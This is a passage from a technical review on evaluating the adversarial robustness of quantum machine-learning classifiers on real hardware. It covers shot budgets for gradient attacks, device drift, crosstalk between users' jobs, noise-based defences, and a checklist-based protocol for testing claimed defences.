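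A single perturbation that works on many images would further reduce the number of measurements needed per image. *Generating Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers* (2024) reports high misclassification rates for such perturbations on images of digits and clothing. *Universal Adversarial Examples and Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers* (2021) reports altered inputs that fool several different quantum classifiers. An attacker might therefore compute such inputs on small, easily simulated circuits and use them against a larger one.

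Evidence is mixed on whether attacks developed against classical networks also work on quantum classifiers. Such attacks partly worked against the classifier of Lu and colleagues but largely failed in West and colleagues' *Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale* (2022). *A hardware efficient quantum residual neural network without post-selection* (2026) also reports limited transfer. But in *RobQuNNs* (2024), attacks transferred well in both directions between a classical network and hybrid networks that filter images with small quantum circuits.

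The 2022 benchmark suggests that future quantum classifiers will rely on features that classical networks can't detect, which would make transfer even harder. But an attacker could train an imitation of the target instead of using an unrelated network. At 100 shots per prediction, the 5 × 10⁸ shots of the worked case would provide five million predictions for that training. It is unknown whether a classical model could imitate a classifier that is hard to simulate.

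Some attacks don't reconstruct the gradient. Simultaneous perturbation (SPSA) changes all the features at once in a random pattern and compares two outputs, so each estimate takes two circuits regardless of d. The estimates are much noisier, and larger perturbations reduce the noise but make the slope less accurate. Li and colleagues leave open whether SPSA can improve on their exponent. Random searches are another option. At 1,000 shots per evaluation, 5 × 10⁸ shots would allow 500,000 evaluations, five times the maximum that Jin and colleagues' genetic algorithm uses on one image. Shot noise hinders these searches too, because they have to detect small differences between scores.

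### Attacks that fail for lack of shots

The classifier in the ibm_boston experiment had an accuracy of 42% under an attack with two shots per pixel and 14% under one with 2,048. Its settings, its decision boundary and its adversarial examples were the same both times. Someone who tested it only with two shots per pixel could have reported an accuracy three times as high as it had under the stronger attack.

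A failed attack that used few shots is therefore not evidence that the model is robust. The tester can increase the number of shots until the attack's success rate stops rising. If the circuit is small enough to simulate, an attack that uses the exact gradient is a stricter test and takes fewer resources. Here it lowered accuracy to 10%.

Li and colleagues recommend that robustness studies report their shot budgets. They also suggest defences that make gradients harder to measure, for example by adding controlled noise. Such a defence could raise measured robust accuracy at a fixed number of shots even if every adversarial example remained unchanged.

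## Differences between devices, drift and conditions of use

Robust accuracy measured on one processor may not hold on another, or on the same processor a week later. No published study appears to have run the same trained classifier and adversarial examples on several processors or over several weeks. However, researchers have tracked error rates over months and measured how the accuracy of quantum classifiers on clean inputs changes with those rates.

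### How much error rates vary

Dasgupta and Humble (2021), in *Stability of Noisy Quantum Computing Devices*, collected 22 months of calibration data from Yorktown, a five-qubit IBM processor. In July 2020, the coherence times of two neighbouring qubits, which measure how long a qubit keeps its phase relation, fell from about 80 microseconds to 31 and 24. The gate connecting the two also became slower. As a result, the number of these gates that fit within the coherence time fell by more than two-thirds. Dasgupta and Humble also compared the qubits of a 27-qubit processor, Toronto, during one half-hour. For two of them, the ranges of measured preparation and readout errors did not overlap.

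Newer processors still drift. *Claim against Measurement* (2026) reports that when the same circuit was run throughout a 12-hour session on IBM's Brussels processor, its average output moved by about 0.14 on the scale from −1 to 1. On Euro-Q-Exa, a 54-qubit processor made by IQM, the time of measurement accounted for 55% of the variation in results over one weekend, so thirty repetitions at one time gave only about as much information as two independent ones. The same problem arises if an experimenter runs 50 attacked images within an hour, because any error specific to that hour affects all of them.

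The qubits a circuit runs on can also change without the user requesting it. *Instanton tunnelling as a verifiable benchmark for digital quantum simulation* (2026) describes repeated runs on IBM's Kingston and Fez processors. On one day, the compiler, which translates a circuit into operations on particular physical qubits, chose different qubits for later runs than for the first, although its random seed and the published median error rates had not changed. Drift affected the results about as much as the choice of qubits did, and it could appear within an hour.

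Drift doesn't spoil every experiment. *Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models* (2026) reports consistent results from a physics simulation repeated on ibm_boston over several weeks, although the researchers had no control over the calibrations. They chose the best available qubits afresh for each run. Some differences between devices also last. In *Quantum Computer Fingerprinting using Error Syndromes* (2025), error patterns still identified individual quantum computers after four days and several recalibrations, so an attack tuned to one device's errors might work for days.

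### Classifiers whose accuracy changed with the hardware

*QuantumNAT* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) tested a classifier of four handwritten digits that was 87% accurate in noiseless simulation. Its accuracy was 73% on IBM's Santiago processor, 56% on Lima and 23% on Yorktown, compared with about 25% for guessing. Yorktown's error rate was five times Santiago's. An adversarial test on Yorktown would have been pointless because the attack could hardly have lowered accuracy further.

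Wang and colleagues improved accuracy by inserting simulated device errors during training and by rescaling the measured outputs. They show that noise turns an output y into γy + β, where the shift β can depend on the input. The rescaling subtracts the average output of a batch of images from each output and divides by the spread of the batch's outputs, which removes γ and the average shift.

This rescaling makes each prediction depend on the other images in the batch, so robust accuracy depends on how many images in a batch the attacker can change. Suppose a two-class classifier centres its outputs this way, and the two classes have outputs of 0.2 and −0.2. An attack that lowers a single image of the first class to −0.1 succeeds, because the average stays close to zero. If the attacker does the same to every image of the first class, and these make up half the batch, the average falls to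 −0.15 and all the attacks fail, because −0.1 is still above it.

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Battle Against Fluctuating Quantum Noise*, simulated a similar classifier using noise settings from a year of daily calibration data for Belem, another IBM processor. They had trained it for the first day's noise, and its accuracy stayed above 80% until day 22. On day 24, after error rates had risen, its accuracy was 22%. A second version of the classifier fell from 79% in February to 22.5% on 15 March, then recovered to 80.5% nine days later without any retraining. The worst errors had also moved from one pair of qubits to another.

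Hu and colleagues built a library of shortened circuits, each adapted to a typical pattern of noise, and a program that selects one based on the latest calibration. On a seven-qubit IBM processor, this raised accuracy on an earthquake-detection task by 12.5%. But each circuit has its own decision boundary, so testing one does not establish the robustness of the others, and an attack designed for one becomes a transfer attack when the program switches to another.

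Quantum kernel classifiers, which use a quantum circuit to compare pairs of inputs, also vary more than classical ones. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Quantum Kernel Stability in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), 24 runs on one data set had an average accuracy of 91.8%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and a worst result of 75.6%. XGBoost, a classical method based on decision trees, averaged 98.9% with a standard deviation of 0.08 points. Hardware explains only part of the quantum classifier's spread, because the 24 runs used different random seeds as well as different machines, and the four runs on a noiseless simulator still had a standard deviation of about one point.

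Training on the device can compensate for some changes in the device. In *Precise Image Generation on Current Noisy Quantum Computing Devices* (2023), an image generator became less accurate when the calibration of an IBM processor changed during training, but recovered as training continued. The robustness of a classifier that keeps training in this way is harder to measure, because the classifier keeps changing.

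### How drift changes the outcome of an attack

Drift can change whether an attack succeeds without changing clean predictions. Suppose a two-class classifier reads out a qubit on Santiago. According to the calibration that Wang and colleagues quote, this qubit misreads 0 as 1 1.6% of the time and 1 as 0 2.2% of the time. If the true probability of 0 is p, the measured probability is 0.022 + 0.962p. If drift raises the rate of misreading 0 as 1 to 8%, the measured probability becomes 0.022 + 0.898p.

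| Input | True p | Reported before drift | Reported after drift | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class, clean | 0.90 | 0.888 | 0.830 | Correct both times |
| First class, attacked | 0.52 | 0.522 | 0.489 | Attack fails, then succeeds |
| Second class, clean | 0.20 | 0.214 | 0.202 | Correct both times |
| Second class, attacked | 0.52 | 0.522 | 0.489 | Attack succeeds, then fails |

Both clean images keep their labels by a wide margin, so checking clean accuracy would not reveal any change. Correcting for readout errors with the old calibration doesn't help either, because it changes 0.489 to 0.485, which is still below 0.5.

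Changes in gate errors can also flip a label. Suppose the readout errors stay at their drifted values and an input has a noiseless output of z = 0.1. If gate errors shrink this output to 0.08, the processor reports 0.014, which gives the first class. If the gates get worse and shrink the output to 0.05, the processor reports −0.013, which gives the second class if there are enough shots.

In the table, the reported output z of the attacked images moves by about 0.07, which is half as far as the circuit's output drifted on Brussels. An attacker can allow for such shifts by pushing an image well past the decision boundary. Drift therefore matters most in tests that look for the smallest successful perturbation.

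*Reliable Devices Yield Stable Quantum Computations* (Dasgupta and Humble, 2023) derives an upper limit on how far a circuit's average output can move when the distribution of the device's noise changes by a given amount, and confirms it in simulations of an IBM processor. The operator of a classifier could use such a limit to identify predictions so close to the decision boundary that a given amount of drift could change them.

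### Telling drift from tampering

Changed results may also mean that the provider is no longer running the right circuit. *QML-PipeGuard* (Yeniaras, 2026) considers a cloud provider that secretly replaces a customer's circuit, perhaps with one that is cheaper to run and gives the same answers on the customer's test data. To detect this, the customer regularly runs some reference inputs and measures each output qubit along the x, y and z axes. The averages form a fingerprint, and the system stops if any of them differs from its earlier value by more than a set tolerance.

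The tolerance must be large enough that ordinary drift doesn't set off the alarm, but small enough to catch a replacement. The three averages are the coordinates of the qubit's state, so if the state moves by a distance δ, at least one coordinate changes by δ/√3 or more. To detect a shift of 0.5, the tolerance must therefore be below about 0.29.

Yeniaras chose a tolerance of 0.15 and tested the method on Fez with a two-qubit circuit for detecting network intrusions. The replacement circuit contained extra gates that do not affect measurements along the z axis. A check along that axis alone found a difference of only 0.001, but the complete fingerprint differed by up to 0.489, enough to detect the replacement. Three fingerprints of the original circuit, all from one 30-second job, differed by at most 0.067, mostly because of shot noise.

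Over longer periods, the method has a much smaller margin. Honest fingerprints from two jobs 31 minutes apart differed by up to 0.27, which would have set off the alarm and is only just below the limit of 0.29. Yeniaras had not fixed the choice of qubits, which may explain much of the difference, and recommends comparing results with a trusted earlier run on the same qubits. A simulation is a poor substitute for that run, because its fingerprint differed from the honest hardware results by 0.21 in one job and 0.42 in the other.

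The method does not distinguish unusually large drift from an attack, and stops the system in both cases. It does not detect adversarial examples, which leave the circuit unchanged. Passing the check also does not mean that repeating an adversarial test would give the same result. With a tolerance of 0.15, an output z can shift by up to 0.15 without raising an alarm, and a shift of less than half that size reversed the outcome of both attacks in the table.

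### What it costs to load an image

Hardware also limits which inputs researchers can test. Amplitude encoding requires long circuits, as *Radio Signal Classification by Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning* (2023) also describes, and every gate adds errors. In *Classification of the Fashion-MNIST Dataset on a Quantum Computer* (2024), the best accuracy in classifying ten kinds of clothing on IBM's Kolkata processor was about 40%. The measured results for different images became more alike as the number of two-qubit gates rose.

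West, Nakhl and colleagues (2023), in *Drastic Circuit Depth Reductions with Preserved Adversarial Robustness by Approximate Encoding*, loaded approximate versions of the images instead. They stored 784 pixels in nine qubits, with two pixels in each complex amplitude. For each image, a classical program searched for a shallow circuit that prepares a state with about 60% fidelity to the exact one. They tried three search methods, including a genetic algorithm. The resulting circuits had about a hundredth as many two-qubit gates as exact encoding, and simulated classifiers kept most of their accuracy.

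West and colleagues used five qubits of a 27-qubit IBM processor, ibm_algiers, to distinguish squares from crosses in 8 × 8 images. Accuracy reached 96% with approximate encoding, while exact encoding did no better than guessing. They also tested adversarial images computed for a classical convolutional network, with pixel changes of up to 0.1. The quantum classifiers with approximate encoding were more robust to these images than the classical networks were. Each test used 500 images and ran three times.

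The comparison favoured the quantum classifiers, because the attack was designed for one of the classical networks and then transferred to the other models. In simulation, West and colleagues also transferred attacks from a quantum classifier with exact encoding, and the versions with approximate encoding partly resisted them. They suggest that approximate encoding obscures the fine details on which an adversarial perturbation depends. That is plausible for perturbations designed without knowledge of the encoding, but an adaptive attacker could alter the coarse features that the encoding preserves. The search for an encoding circuit may also mask gradients, but an attacker might get around this by calculating them as if the encoding were exact.

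Approximate encoding also weakens any guarantee about pixel changes. With exact amplitude encoding, two almost identical images produce almost identical states. If each prepared state has a fidelity of only 0.6 to its target, the fidelity between the two can be as low as

(2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04

A certificate that covers fidelities above 0.8 then no longer guarantees that the two images get the same label. How much the states differ depends on the search. A genetic algorithm makes random choices, so it could find quite different circuits for similar images.

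### Attacking the image or its compressed version

Most hardware studies give the processor only a few numbers to avoid resource-intensive encoding. Wang and colleagues averaged images of 24 × 24 pixels down to 4 × 4 for their four-class task. Park, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification on IBM Quantum Computers*, used a trained classical layer to turn 784 pixels into 12 rotation angles. Their ten-class classifier has 9,550 trained classical parameters and only 15 in the quantum circuit. It scored 79% in simulation and 74% on ibm_yonsei, a 127-qubit processor. A purely classical network of nearly the same size scored 82%.

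The compression step determines how a limit on pixel changes translates into a limit on the circuit's inputs. If the program averages pixels, changing every pixel by at most ε changes each average by at most ε. A trained layer can amplify the change, because each angle is a weighted sum of all the pixels. With 784 weights of average size 0.02, a change of 0.05 in every pixel can shift an angle by

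784 × 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.8 radians

Even if a circuit withstands changes of 0.3 radians in its angles, the smaller of the two limits in the hardware test by Ajmal and colleagues, the complete classifier could still fail on images with barely visible changes, because a robust quantum circuit doesn't remove weaknesses in the classical layer.

### What cloud users and attackers can control

Park and colleagues used ibm_yonsei through IBM's cloud service. They fixed the physical qubits, the compiler's random seed, the number of shots and the error mitigation, but could not keep the calibration constant, so they submitted their runs close together, on the same day if possible. *Toward Standardized Quantum Provenance* (2026) says that results need time-stamped calibration data to be reproducible, because qubits can change significantly within hours.

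Even a small test can take long enough for drift to affect the results. Classifying 75 images took Park and colleagues 87 minutes, most of it overhead and waiting time. If an experimenter classified all the clean images first and then all the attacked ones, the device would run each attacked image about an hour and a half after its clean version.

Running four images at once on separate groups of qubits cut the time to 23 minutes. Average accuracy did not change measurably, but its standard deviation over three repetitions rose from 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points. One likely reason is that the groups have different errors. If a clean image ran on one group and its attacked version on another, the difference between their results would include the effect of using different qubits.

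An attacker who has the trained parameters but doesn't know which qubits, compiled circuit or mitigation the operator uses can compute attacks only for the ideal classifier. This may not be much of an obstacle, since an attacker with an account on the same service may be able to run trial circuits on the same processor. The attacker can also build in a safety margin. For example, a drift of 0.14 will not undo an attack that lowers z to −0.3 in simulation.

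A cloud provider knows far more, because the customer uploads the complete circuit. With angle encoding, the gate angles contain both the trained settings and the input. But in a design like Park and colleagues', the classical layers can stay on the customer's computer, and the provider would need those layers to work out which pixel changes produce a given change in the angles.

Attackers may try to copy a classifier from its outputs. *Quantum Neural Network Extraction Attack via Split Co-Teaching* (2024) describes noise as an obstacle to this, partly because noise changes over time. On one quantum computer, error rates varied within a day by 31% for single-qubit gates and 10% for two-qubit gates. The proposed attack handles unreliable outputs by training two networks that select reliable examples for each other.

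### Interference from another user's job

Brügmann and colleagues demonstrated a physical attack on a trapped-ion processor, in which operations from another job disturbed a classifier's qubits. They report that such interference can have a similar effect to an adversarial example without changing the input image.

The demonstration makes the strong assumptions that the attacker fully knows the model, that the provider runs both jobs at the same time, and that the attacker knows when the classifier's operations run. According to *Crosstalk In Contemporary Quantum Devices*, providers still control job scheduling and generally do not offer this kind of sharing. Sharing may become more attractive as processors grow, since a 12-qubit classifier leaves most of a 127-qubit chip idle.

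Tests that change only images cannot reveal this weakness, and adversarial training on altered images does not prepare a classifier for it. A robustness certificate does not protect against it either, because the certificate is valid only for a fixed process, and the interference changes that process. *Crosstalk Attacks and Defence in a Shared Quantum Computing Environment* (2024) tested three countermeasures in simulation, all of which helped to varying degrees: keeping circuits apart, optimizing the choice of qubits, and adding spectator qubits.

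### Noise-based defences on better hardware

Operators want less noise because it improves accuracy, but reducing noise weakens any defence that depends on it. Error mitigation can already weaken such a defence. If uniform noise has halved a classifier's outputs and mitigation restores them, the outputs change twice as much under an attack and the classifier's certificates grow, but its labels and adversarial examples stay the same.

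Attackers can use mitigation too. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring quantum neural network trainability through reusable calibration*, measure how noise affects a reference circuit with the same arrangement of gates as the classifier, then use that one calibration throughout training to correct the classifier's outputs and gradients. They developed the method for training, but in circuits that add each pixel to a trained offset, the gradient with respect to the offsets is also the gradient with respect to the pixels, so an attacker can use it to alter the input. Mitigation does not remove the need for extra shots, because doubling an output to correct for noise also doubles its statistical error.

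How well error mitigation works also varies over time. *Assessing the Stability of Noisy Quantum Computation* (2022) points out that mitigation methods usually assume constant noise, although readout errors on an IBM processor varied considerably across the chip and over time. *Claim against Measurement* examines zero-noise extrapolation, which runs a circuit at several artificially increased noise levels and estimates the result for zero noise. On Euro-Q-Exa, the method's apparent benefit grew by a factor of 3.4 in twelve hours. On an IBM processor with low error rates, the method made the results of a shallow circuit worse because it amplified the shot noise more than it reduced the error. A change in how well mitigation works can move predictions across the decision boundary, just as a change in the hardware can.

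Error correction would go further by spreading the information of one logical qubit over many physical qubits and repairing errors during the computation, which can make the remaining error rate very small. The guarantee that Du and colleagues derived from depolarizing noise would then almost disappear. For a classifier with a noiseless probability of 0.9, it would cover a distance of only about 0.01 at a noise strength of 0.01 and about 0.001 at 0.001. The simple bound would not change. The reduced sensitivity that Zhang and colleagues attribute to hardware noise would also vanish, since their formula gives no reduction for a noiseless circuit.

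An operator could still add noise deliberately, for example with the random rotations of Huang and colleagues, or keep an approximate encoding on a machine that no longer needs it. Either choice could reduce the accuracy that better hardware would otherwise provide. Classical networks can use added noise too, as the QShield audit showed.

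## What an experiment on a physical device would need to show

To support a claimed defence, an experiment must show that fooling the defended classifier takes larger changes to the input than fooling an undefended one, even when the attacker designs the attack for the defended version. No experiment on a quantum processor appears to have shown this. Ren et al. and Zhang et al. seem to have tested their retrained classifiers only on perturbations made for earlier versions, and Jin et al. did not attack the undefended design on their ion. Azimi et al. list audits on real hardware as an open task.

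Two sets of guidelines cover much of what such an experiment needs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues collected the mistakes that had led researchers to overestimate classical defences. They warn against following their list mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item, and one of the strongest defences at the time, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, fails at least one. Azimi and colleagues based a twelve-item checklist for hybrid quantum-classical networks on their simulated audits.

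| Item in the QShield checklist | What a physical device adds |
|---|---|
| 1. Specify the quantum computation as it actually runs | Name the qubits, compiled circuit, shots, error mitigation and calibration time |
| 2. Check whether a classical computer can reproduce the measurement statistics | Check how closely a simulation matches the device |
| 3. Check whether the circuit's output depends on the input | The effect of the input must exceed shot noise and drift |
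| 4. Remove randomness or average over it | Nobody can switch off shot noise, so averaging takes more shots |
| 5. Run attacks at full strength | Increase shots as well as steps |
| 6. Test for gradient masking | Compare measured gradients with simulated ones |
| 7. Retrain classical controls that match every non-quantum part | Give their outputs the same shot noise and readout errors |
| 8. Compare with adversarial training and other robust classical methods | Nothing, since these run on ordinary computers |
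| 9. Repeat the training several times | Repeat the test on several days and devices |
| 10. Vary the noise | Vary the physical noise too |
| 11. Report several losses and each class separately, and check that clean accuracies agree between tests | Readout bias can favour one class, and clean accuracy can drift |
| 12. Measure how much the quantum part contributes | Swap recorded results between images |

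### A claim that an attack can refute

Carlini and colleagues ask for a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Without one, no experiment could contradict a claim of robustness. For the 20-qubit letter classifier of Zhang and colleagues, the threat model might include an attacker who knows the circuit and the device and may change each pixel by up to 10% of the brightness range. A testable claim might then be that the defended version has a robust accuracy at least five percentage points higher than the undefended version, with nearly the same clean accuracy.

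The guidelines assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They allow the defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Shot noise meets both conditions, because every measurement produces fresh random results. A constant hardware error, such as a gate that always rotates its qubit slightly too far, does not, because an attacker can learn it from repeated queries and allow for it. The tester should therefore tell the attacker which qubits are used and provide the compiled circuit, the latest calibration and the details of any error mitigation.

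A publication should also state which machine trained the classifier, which computed the attack, which classified the clean and attacked images, and how many shots each prediction used. Carlini and colleagues recommend releasing the code and the trained model. When some of them examined the 2018 defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them. For a hardware experiment, other researchers would also need the adversarial images and the raw measurement counts.

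### Attacking the finished classifier

The tester has to design new attacks after the last round of training. These attacks can be too weak even when the tester makes a serious effort. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke thirteen published defences that their inventors had already tested with adaptive attacks.

An experiment needs to test a physical quantum classifier with attacks from several sources. Gradients measured on the device include its errors, so they can reveal weak points that the ideal circuit doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues argue that only adversarial examples generated on hardware can test a physical classifier faithfully. But measured gradients also contain shot noise, which can hide the direction in which an attack should change the input. A simulator gives exact gradients, but for a slightly different classifier. If attacks using measured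 gradients fail while the processor misclassifies adversarial examples from the simulator, the measured gradients were hiding the classifier's vulnerability.

Examples made for other models can get around masking too. Carlini and colleagues suggest making them on the undefended version of the same model or on an adversarially trained network. In the QShield audit, examples made on copies without randomness lowered worst-case robust accuracy by up to 2.5 points.

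Carlini and colleagues write that FGSM, a one-step attack, should never be the only attack in an evaluation. For attacks with many steps, they recommend doubling the number of steps to check that the success rate no longer rises. On a quantum processor, the tester should also double the number of shots in a separate check, because an attack can stop improving with more steps while its gradients are still too noisy.

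An attack can also fail because of a programming error. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) cautions that adaptive evaluations can contain bugs. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes planting adversarial examples in a defence and checking that the attack finds them. On a two-class quantum classifier, a tester could do this by moving the decision threshold. Suppose a clean image has p = 0.80, and simulation shows that an allowed change can lower p to 0.75. If the tester moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.77, the changed image becomes an adversarial example, and an attack that can't find one has too few shots or a bug.

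Allowing very large changes to the image provides another check on the attack. If the attacker may change every pixel by half the brightness range, any image can be made uniformly grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If the measured accuracy is still better than guessing, the attack is flawed.

### Choosing the strongest attack per image

Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as fooled if any of the attacks succeeds on it. On a quantum processor, shot noise can make failed attacks count as successes under this rule. Suppose an image has a true output of z = 0.05 under each of 20 attacks, so every attack has failed. Each estimate of z from 1,000 shots has about a 6% chance of giving the wrong label, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 69%.

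The tester can avoid this by using one set of shots to find the most damaging attack on each image and a new set to score that attack. Azimi and colleagues did something similar in simulation, running selected adversarial inputs through their randomized networks another 20 times.

Random changes of the same size as the attack's show how many errors occur without using a gradient. In simulation, Ajmal and colleagues fooled their more accurate classifier on 71.7% of malicious samples using FGSM with a limit of 0.5, but on 3.5% using random changes. If the two rates were similar on a processor, the gradient would have added little to the attack's success.

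### Three machines and a range of noise levels

The experimenter should run the same trained settings on the same clean and attacked images in exact simulation, under a device noise model, and on the processor, which Maußner and Reers did not do.

Suppose robust accuracy is 60% in exact simulation, 61% under the noise model and 75% on the processor. If an attack that uses gradients measured on the processor then lowers accuracy there to 60%, the extra 15 points came from a mismatch between the simulated and physical classifiers. This mismatch was probably also the problem in the trapped-ion experiment of Brügmann and colleagues.

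Clean accuracy belongs beside every one of these figures, for each class separately, because readout bias can make one class look robust.

If the claim is that noise protects the classifier, the experimenter should also vary the noise. Zhang and colleagues' processor uses the controlled-Z gate as its two-qubit gate. Applying this gate twice has no net effect, so three in a row ideally do the same as one, but with roughly three times the error. Tripling every controlled-Z gate in their circuit would cut the share of runs without a two-qubit error from about a third to 4%. Tripling one in five would leave about 21%, which is a more useful comparison. To lower the noise, the experimenter can choose better qubits.

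At each noise level, the experimenter should measure the smallest change to an image that flips its label. The measurements should cover both classes and use enough shots to make up for the weaker output. If the required change grows with the noise level in both classes, the noise has made the images harder to misclassify, which uniform noise cannot do.

### Classical controls

Comparing the quantum classifier with a classical network that uses the same preprocessing shows whether the robustness comes from steps such as averaging pixels or compressing the image. To match the quantum classifier's noise as well, the experimenter can pass the network's output through a simple simulation of the measurement. For example, if the network gives p = 0.8, the simulation can shrink this to 0.65, as depolarizing noise with λ = 0.5 would, apply the device's misreading rates, and then draw 1,000 outcomes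 with the resulting probability. If the quantum classifier was trained on the device, the experimenter should train the network with this noise too.

Comparing a quantum defence with an adversarially trained classical network would help show whether the defence has practical value. A defence may have a real effect and still be far weaker than a method that needs no quantum computer, as QShield-Net was in simulation.

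In a hybrid classifier, the experimenter also has to check that the quantum circuit contributes to the classification. One way is to swap the circuit's recorded results between images before the classical layers use them, which requires no further runs on the quantum processor. If accuracy stays the same, the circuit was not providing useful information about individual images.

### What the attack costs

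The letter classifier of Zhang and colleagues has 169 input features, and measuring each slope takes two circuits. With 1,000 shots per circuit and 100 attack steps, one image takes

169 × 2 × 1,000 × 100 = 33.8 million shots

*When cheap gradients fail* assumes 100 microseconds per shot. At that rate, the attack takes about 56 minutes per image, or 39 days for 1,000 images. Attacking an undefended classifier as well, for comparison, doubles the time.

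Even 1,000 shots per circuit may be too few to measure the gradient's direction accurately. Each measured slope of z then has a standard error of up to 0.022, and the 169 errors combine to about 0.29. The measured gradient points about 16 degrees away from the true one if the true gradient has a length of 1, and about 45 degrees away if its length is only 0.29.

Computing the attack on a simulator, which can easily handle 20 qubits, avoids nearly all of this processor time. The processor then only has to classify the clean image and the adversarial example, which takes 2,000 shots, or 0.2 seconds, per image. For 1,000 images, this takes a little over three minutes instead of 39 days.

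Gradients measured on the device are still needed to find weak points that exist only there, but a random sample of the images that the simulated attacks failed on is enough to start with. Ten more steps from the best simulated attempt take about 5.6 minutes per image, or 4.7 hours for 50 images. If the attack changes only the 25 or so most sensitive pixels, as in Zhang and colleagues' work, all 50 images take about 42 minutes. SPSA gives noisier gradient estimates, but 100 steps would take only 20 seconds per image.

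The sample also shows how far to trust the simulated attacks. Suppose 60% of all images survive them, and attacks using measured gradients then succeed on five of the 50 sampled survivors. Robust accuracy is about 54%. If they succeed on 25, it is about 30%, and the simulated attacks were a poor substitute.

### How many images, training runs and days

To detect a difference Δ between two classifiers tested on separate sets of images, each classifier needs about

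n = 7.85 · 2p(1 − p) / Δ²

images, where p is their average robust accuracy. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a five-point difference near 50%, n is about 1,570. With 50 images per classifier, as in several hardware tests, only differences of about 28 points are detectable with the same reliability. With 100 images, the limit is about 20 points.

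Testing both classifiers on the same images reduces the number, because images that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better. The formula becomes

n = 7.85 · D / Δ²

where D is the share of images that only one of the two classifiers gets right. If D is 20%, about 630 images are enough to detect a five-point difference. If D is 10%, about 310 are.

An experiment that compares training methods needs repeated training runs, because testing on more images does not remove the variation between runs. In the QShield audit, the standard deviation of robust accuracy between runs reached 4.2 points. Ajmal and colleagues found a standard deviation of 8 points in clean accuracy over five random starts of the same small circuit. With a standard deviation of 4 points, detecting a five-point difference between two training methods takes about ten runs of each, even with unlimited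 test images. A claim about a single trained classifier doesn't need repeated runs.

Because quantum devices drift, the experimenter should repeat the test on different days. Within a day, the experimenter should mix clean and attacked images and both classifiers in the same batch. Ajmal and colleagues submitted all the circuits for each of their tests as a single batch so that they shared one calibration. Sharing a calibration makes the comparison fair, but it can't show whether the result will hold after the next calibration. Suppose a defence leads by 9, 1 and 6 points on three days. The average is 5.3 points, but the 95% interval based on the three daily results runs from about −5 to 15. Testing hundreds of images per day would not make up for having so few days. Similarly, a claim about processors in general requires results from several processors.

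With so many noise levels, devices and controls, some differences will look significant by chance. Azimi and colleagues fixed their comparisons in advance. Of their 24 intervals for the quantum parts of QShield-Net, three excluded zero, and chance alone would produce about one. None of the three effects appeared on another data set. Experimenters testing hardware should likewise state their main comparison before the first run.

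### What present machines can do

Measuring gradients takes most of the processor time in the complete protocol, and the rest is feasible on present machines. Suppose a tester compares two classifiers on 630 images. For each image and classifier, the processor runs the clean image, 20 adversarial candidates from simulators and other models, a repeat of the strongest candidate, and a randomly changed version. That makes 23 circuits per image for each classifier, or about 29,000 in total. At 1,000 shots each, they take about 48 minutes. Repeating the test on three days and two processors takes under five hours in total.

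A laboratory with its own processor can run 29,000 circuits, since Ren and colleagues ran about seven times as many to train their image classifier. For cloud users, overhead is the larger obstacle. At the pace of Park and colleagues' cloud experiment, 29,000 circuits would take more than three weeks. Cloud users can start with a smaller test. Ajmal and colleagues needed only 150 circuits for their attack experiment, or about 15 seconds of measurement at 100 microseconds per shot.

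Small tests are more useful for refuting defences than for confirming them. If an attack fools a supposedly robust classifier on 40 of 50 randomly chosen images, the classifier's robust accuracy is probably below 33%, even if its inventors reported a higher figure. But even if the attack fails on all 50, a stronger attack might still succeed.

The objection is stronger for circuits that nobody can simulate. The tester has to measure every gradient and may not be able to run a thorough attack, so the defender can claim robustness only against attackers limited to a stated number of shots. Carlini and colleagues doubt that many realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, because the extra steps take little time on ordinary computers. For the letter classifier, 1,000 steps with measured gradients would take 9.4 hours per image. A limit on shots could therefore be realistic on a quantum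 processor, as long as the attacker has no method that needs fewer shots.

### Which explanation the results favour

Several of the outcomes below can occur together. Even a result that favours quantum processing would not show that quantum hardware is needed if an ordinary computer can simulate the circuit, because the simulated classifier would be just as robust.

| Outcome | Explanation it favours |
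|---|---|
| Adversarial examples made for the old version fail, but new ones succeed | The defence only protects against known examples |
| Attacks with measured gradients fail, but simulated or transferred examples fool the processor | Masked gradients |
| The attack keeps improving with more shots | Masked gradients, with shot noise as the cause |
| Simulated attacks fail on the processor, but attacks with measured gradients succeed | A mismatch between the simulated and physical classifiers |
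| Accuracy under attack is unchanged, but clean accuracy has fallen to nearly the same level | Loss of accuracy, with no gain in robustness |
| The gain is absent in exact simulation, and the smallest successful change grows with noise in both classes | Noise that has moved the decision boundary |
| A classical network with the same added noise gains as much | Noise, with no need for a quantum processor |
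| A classical network with the same preprocessing gains as much without added noise | Classical preprocessing |
| The gain appears in exact simulation and on the processor, is absent in the matched classical networks, and disappears when the experimenter swaps the circuit's results between images | Quantum processing |
| The gain appears on only one day or one device | Drift or a peculiarity of that device |
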